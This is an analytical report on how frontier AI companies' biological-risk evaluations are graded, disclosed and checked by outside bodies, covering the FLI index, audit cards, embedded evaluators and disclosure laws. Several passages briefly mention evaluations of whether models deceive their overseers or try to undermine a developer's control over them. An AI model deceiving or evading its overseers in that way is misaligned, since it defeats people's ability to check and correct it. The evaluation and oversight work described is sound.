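| Edition | Models assessed | Indicators | Reviewers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
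|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 6 | C+ (2.50) | C (2.20) | C- (1.80) |
| Winter 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35 | 8 | B (3.18) | B (3.00) | C+ (2.68) |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 7 | C+ | C+ | C+ |

All three grades rose by at least two-thirds of a point in the Winter 2025 edition, published that December. The evidence had worsened in one important respect, because Anthropic had not run an uplift trial for Sonnet 4.5 and no other company had run one for its flagship. The Future of Life Institute described this as a deterioration but still raised Anthropic's grade. Its reviewers still doubted that the tests measured the real danger. In biology, they objected that companies relied on specific tasks and did little to test models under realistic or adversarial conditions.

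Google DeepMind's rise is the most informative because the institute assessed the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both times. The model's average rose from 1.80 to 2.68, just short of a B-. By December the company had answered the institute's survey and published a full technical report, which included some of the details about tools and attempts missing from its preview card. The reviewers now commended all three leaders for strong elicitation. Google DeepMind may have tested the model just as thoroughly before the summer grades without reporting it. Two new reviewers had also joined the panel, which could account for part of the change.

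In July 2026 Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades fell back to a C+, while Google DeepMind's did not change. The Future of Life Institute rated OpenAI's risk assessment the best of the three because OpenAI tested for more kinds of risk and worked with a wider variety of outside testers. The reviewers again found that no company had run an uplift trial for the flagship model assessed, a gap that one reviewer called "a big threat vector". They also found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its tests.

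The finding about uplift trials is accurate but somewhat harsh, because it counts only trials of the exact model under assessment. Anthropic had run two trials for the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which people with doctorates had to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. The sheets also mention a randomised laboratory trial of novices using several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently the trial by Hong and colleagues. A trial of a slightly older model is still useful evidence if the new model is similar. It becomes less useful with every release, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was a generation newer than the Gemini model in the laboratory trial.

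### One grade for three different verdicts

The three companies with a C+ in July 2026 had reached different conclusions about their models' biological capabilities. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High. Anthropic could not be confident that Opus 4.7 was below its threshold for known weapons, so it kept the stronger safeguards. It placed the model below its threshold for novel weapons. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below even its first biological threshold.

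Of the three companies' verdicts, Google DeepMind's depends most on its tests, because weak evidence matters less when a company has already assumed that its model is dangerous and applied safeguards. According to the grading sheet, Google DeepMind reasoned that the model gives highly accurate and actionable information but that its instructions for critical stages are not novel, or not complete and detailed enough, to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. This is close to what the company said about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it also leaves open how complete the instructions would have to be. The company's C+ grade does not show this reasoning or the question it leaves open.

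The 2026 sheets are more useful here than the grades. For each of the leading companies' flagship models, they record the company's decision, its stated reason, the tests it ran and some details of its methods, so readers can compare the reason with the tests. But the sheets mostly summarise what the company wrote, without assessing whether the conclusion follows.

### How much weight the grades deserve

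The reviewers could weight the indicators however they liked. Under the instructions, one reviewer in July 2025 could have given Anthropic a high grade for its uplift trial, while another gave it a low one because nobody independent had checked its tests. This lets experts use their judgement, but outsiders have no fixed method for deriving a grade from the same evidence.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential to encourage candour, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Anthropic's C+, an average of 2.50, could have come from four reviewers who all thought its work was middling, or from two who gave it an A and two who gave it a D.

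Small differences between grades mean little. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and in the Winter 2025 edition the Future of Life Institute required only three grades per domain. If one of three reviewers changes a grade by a full letter, the average moves by a third of a point. OpenAI's average in Summer 2025 was only a tenth of a point short of a C+, so one reviewer could have accounted for the difference between its grade and Anthropic's.

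Comparisons over time are even less reliable. Besides the changes to the panel, the Future of Life Institute reworded the scale. By July 2026 a C meant partial assessments of uneven quality, little external input, and serious harms that were "mostly controlled". The 2025 scale for this domain covered only whether the company would detect a danger in time. The new one also covers whether harms are under control, which could be due to luck or a weak model. Anthropic's C+ in 2025 and its C+ in 2026 are therefore not quite the same grade. It received a B in between, and the drop from that B may reflect worse testing, or only different reviewers and different criteria.

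The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a more basic limitation, which is that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice. The Summer 2025 sheets gave the length of each company's report: 122 pages for Claude 4, about 31 for o3 and o4-mini, and 17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The grades followed the same order. With only three companies, that may be a coincidence, or the company that wrote the most may also have done the most work. But a company that tests carefully and publishes little will get a worse grade than it deserves, and the institute cannot correct for this because it has no access to the tests.

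Mistakes in the sheets also affect every reviewer. The Summer 2025 sheet listed Google DeepMind's biology tests as having human baselines, although the company's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. This seems to be an error in the company's favour. It was one line among dozens and probably did not change the grade, but human baselines were one of the main things the critics said were missing.

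The Future of Life Institute is also an advocacy group. When it released the Summer 2025 edition of its index, its president, Max Tegmark, said that self-regulation was not working and called for "legally binding safety standards". Since December 2025, the index has included an indicator for whether a company endorses the institute's statement on superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. The indicator is in the information-sharing domain, so it can lower a company's overall grade but not its risk assessment grade.

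The institute also chose the reviewers, some of whom have strong public views. Russell said in July 2025 that some companies were making "token efforts" and that none was doing enough. A panel chosen by an AI company might well have given higher grades. But if the panel is too harsh, it is probably too harsh on every company, which would distort the grades more than the ranking. The choice of reviewers matters less for the factual findings, because anyone can check whether a system card reports an uplift trial.

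### Borrowed evidence

In the Summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers applied their own weights to SaferAI's assessment of the frameworks. Material from AI Lab Watch went into the existential safety domain, not risk assessment. From the Winter 2025 edition on, the institute kept SaferAI's indicators but left all scoring to its reviewers. For the July 2026 edition, SaferAI also supplied the evidence it had collected.

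In July 2025, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute ranked the three leading companies' frameworks in the same order, with Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. The institute's reviewers worked from SaferAI's analysis, so their agreement adds little to SaferAI's findings.

The overlap is smaller in risk assessment, where the institute compiled its own sheets from the system cards and the companies' survey answers. The remark that the reasoning was "usually absent" therefore did not come from SaferAI's ratings, but it is not fully independent of the other critiques, because the institute named Stein-Perlman's two websites among the projects that inspired the index.

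## Secrecy and independent checks

Companies have a serious reason to publish little about their biological tests, since the details could help an attacker. A rubric for grading plans to acquire a biological weapon, like the one Deloitte used in Anthropic's uplift trial, is in effect a list of what a good plan contains. Results can be sensitive too, because they can show an attacker which stages a model handles well, and so where to ask it for help.

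Publishing a test's questions can also spoil the test, because later models may train on them and score well from memory. OpenAI distrusted its results on BioLP-Bench for this reason. A company that keeps its questions private can keep using them, but outsiders then cannot judge their quality.

Ho and Berg thought the security argument was partly valid but doubted it was the whole explanation, because system cards also leave out important details that seem harmless to publish. Their examples were the range of possible scores in Anthropic's uplift trial, the kinds of elicitation a company used, and the identity of its red-teamers (the people who try to get dangerous help from a model). OpenAI did not specify in its card for o3 and o4-mini whether the biological red-teamers who tested its safeguards were experts.

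This answer is convincing for the score range and the testers' qualifications. Knowing that a rubric stops at 100% would not help anyone make a weapon, but it would have settled whether Anthropic's apparent pass mark of 125% was reachable. The answer is less clear-cut for elicitation. The number of attempts and a list of ordinary tools would be of little help to an attacker, but a prompt that gets expert advice from a model could be as useful to an attacker as to a tester. A company could reasonably publish the first two and withhold the prompt.

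Secrecy also makes it harder to notice a weak test, because readers who see only a short summary have to trust the company's account. Ho and Berg pointed out that companies have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, since a worrying result brings extra safety work. McCaslin and colleagues cited Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the drug company Merck's concealment of worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. Neither paper offers evidence that an AI company has done anything similar.

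### Confirmation by someone who has seen the details

Under STREAM, a company that withholds details can instead provide a statement from an independent body that has seen them, such as a government AI institute. McCaslin and colleagues marked the criteria where they expected this to be necessary, and they allowed companies to do the same for any other detail they reasonably believe should stay private. Companies should also report notable disagreements about how to interpret their results, so a report could include an outside reviewer's doubts.

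For Anthropic's uplift trial, the independent body could read the rubric and state publicly whether a group could score above 100%, without revealing any of the rubric's items.

The Future of Life Institute distinguishes between checking that a company ran and reported its tests correctly and judging whether the tests were good and the company interpreted them well. The critics mostly disputed what the companies concluded from the scores and seldom the scores themselves, so a statement that only confirmed the scores would not address most of their objections.

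Some of the necessary sharing already happens. Reed and colleagues note that several developers give outside organisations, such as national AI institutes, many details of their tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, Anthropic arranged for the American and British institutes to receive a minimally redacted copy of its internal report on Claude 4's capabilities. With that report, the institutes could have commented on the verdict for Claude Sonnet 4, but the sheets list no published comment from either.

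### Audit cards

Readers also need a way to judge the outside body. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed that every evaluation of an AI model come with a standard set of background information: who the assessors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. The assessors should also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

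Finding nothing dangerous after two days with a model that refuses harmful requests is much weaker evidence than finding nothing after two months with an unrestricted version. A reader who knows only that "external experts tested the model" cannot tell which kind of test took place.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by companies and some by outside organisations, giving 0 to 2 points for each kind of information. The average was 0.86. Reports averaged 1.25 for information about what the assessors tested, but only 0.35 for information about their access and resources. The lowest average, 0.15, was for information about the integrity of the process, such as conflicts of interest and how the assessors were chosen. Only three reports gave any such information, and it mostly concerned people hired to provide human baselines.

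The scores measure only how much a report discloses, so a poor evaluation could score well. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledged that small teams of assessors may not have time to write an audit card, and that someone would still need to check its accuracy.

### The joint test of o1

The American and British AI Safety Institutes published their joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. It was among the better documented outside evaluations of the period. On Staufer and colleagues' scale, it scored about 1.2 out of 2, compared with 0.89 for OpenAI's own o1 card, but it scored zero on process integrity.

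According to NIST, the American institute's parent agency, the institutes had access to o1 for "a limited period" before OpenAI released it on 5 December. They shared their findings with OpenAI before the release and published them 13 days after it. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped the American team with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

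The institutes compared o1 with four earlier models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| American institute, 40 public cyber challenges | 45% | 35% |
| British institute, cyber tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 46% |
| American institute, multiple-choice questions on biology research | Generally comparable | Generally comparable |

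On the American cyber challenges, o1 solved 18 and the best comparison model solved 14. o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models did, so it and the best comparison model differed on only four. If two equally good models differed on four challenges, the same model would solve all four one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that o1 was better. On the British cyber tasks, o1 did worse than the best comparison model, perhaps because it had trouble calling tools. NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error and called the findings preliminary.

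In the American institute's biology tests, analysis software helped o1 most on questions about DNA and protein sequences, as it had helped o1-preview. The British institute ran its own biology tests but withheld the results, possibly for good security reasons. It could still have said whether its results agreed with the American ones, or whether they gave any reason to doubt OpenAI's verdict.

The exercise measured o1's capabilities but did not test OpenAI's verdict. The institutes ran their own tests instead of checking OpenAI's, and intended the comparisons "only to assess the relative capability improvements of o1". NIST did not mention OpenAI's thresholds in its account. At most, the results suggest that o1 was about as capable in biology as models already on the market, including o1-preview. That supports the "medium" rating for o1 only if OpenAI had rated o1-preview correctly, and Righetti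 had argued a few weeks earlier that nobody could tell whether it had.

### Outside testers in 2025

OpenAI gave outsiders more opportunities to test o3. In a survey reply published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it listed the testers as both government institutes, METR, Pattern Labs and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests whether models deceive the people in charge of them. They received early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. The highest level of access included a version without safety training, and the longest testing period was two to three weeks.

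The testers worked under non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI made the final decision on which excerpts from their reports appeared in its system cards. It said it sometimes paid consultants, but never made payment depend on what they found.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that testing under non-disclosure agreements gave limited assurance. Requiring the company's approval to publish seems the more serious problem, because the company could stop a tester from announcing that a verdict was unsound. An agreement that only protects test questions and trade secrets would still allow that announcement. OpenAI did not always use its right of approval to keep results private, since METR published its own report on o3. But when a tester publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it had nothing to add or lacked permission.

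Outside testing also did not provide the independent check of companies' own tests that the reviewers had found missing at all seven companies. Pattern Labs' cyber challenges, for example, were useful evidence about o3 but did not show what score on OpenAI's professional-level exercises would have counted as High.

OpenAI kept largely the same approach for GPT-5. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists outside assessments of the model's offensive cyber skills and of whether the model could help plan laboratory work, and describes them as supplements to the tests under OpenAI's own framework.

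Outside groups have since reviewed some companies' methods. In October 2025 METR published a summary of its review of OpenAI's methodology for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The 2026 outside review of the chemical and biological verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 came closer to what the critics wanted, because it examined the company's reasoning.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic said it could not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the information and publish their conclusions, which is essentially what McCaslin and colleagues had proposed for biological tests.

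Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that it cannot veto their conclusions.

The first results show how much the right to redact can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, so the reason was competition rather than the danger of an attack. METR was allowed to disclose that material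 had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they usually do not with a system card.

METR also checked one of Anthropic's judgments, with access to private evidence. In its published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But unlike Anthropic, it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The review concerned AI research, but outsiders could check a biological verdict in the same way.

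In November 2026, OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, had reported in September that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that a verdict lacks evidence, since the public may already be using the model.

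Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, much as an audit card would. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, which is the kind of check the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had wanted.

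Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

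Biological and cyber verdicts are mostly outside the announced scope of this work. OpenAI's assessors are to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. METR's first two reports from Anthropic concern AI research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise in which Google and Meta also took part, covered misaligned AI agents inside the companies. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which has the expertise to check a biological verdict, but Anthropic's evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

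Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo had loss of control in mind, but the method could transfer quite easily to biological risk. An evaluator with access to the unpublished questions, rubrics and pass marks could examine a claim such as "this model does not significantly help novices to make a biological weapon".

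### Legal duties

These arrangements are voluntary, but some disclosure is now compulsory. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. This is close to the explanation that Stein-Perlman found missing from system cards, but companies do not have to publish the report in full.

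California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires more public disclosure. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact material to protect public safety or trade secrets, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not explicitly require a company to state what result would have changed its verdict, so a system card with as little reasoning as those of spring 2025 might still comply.
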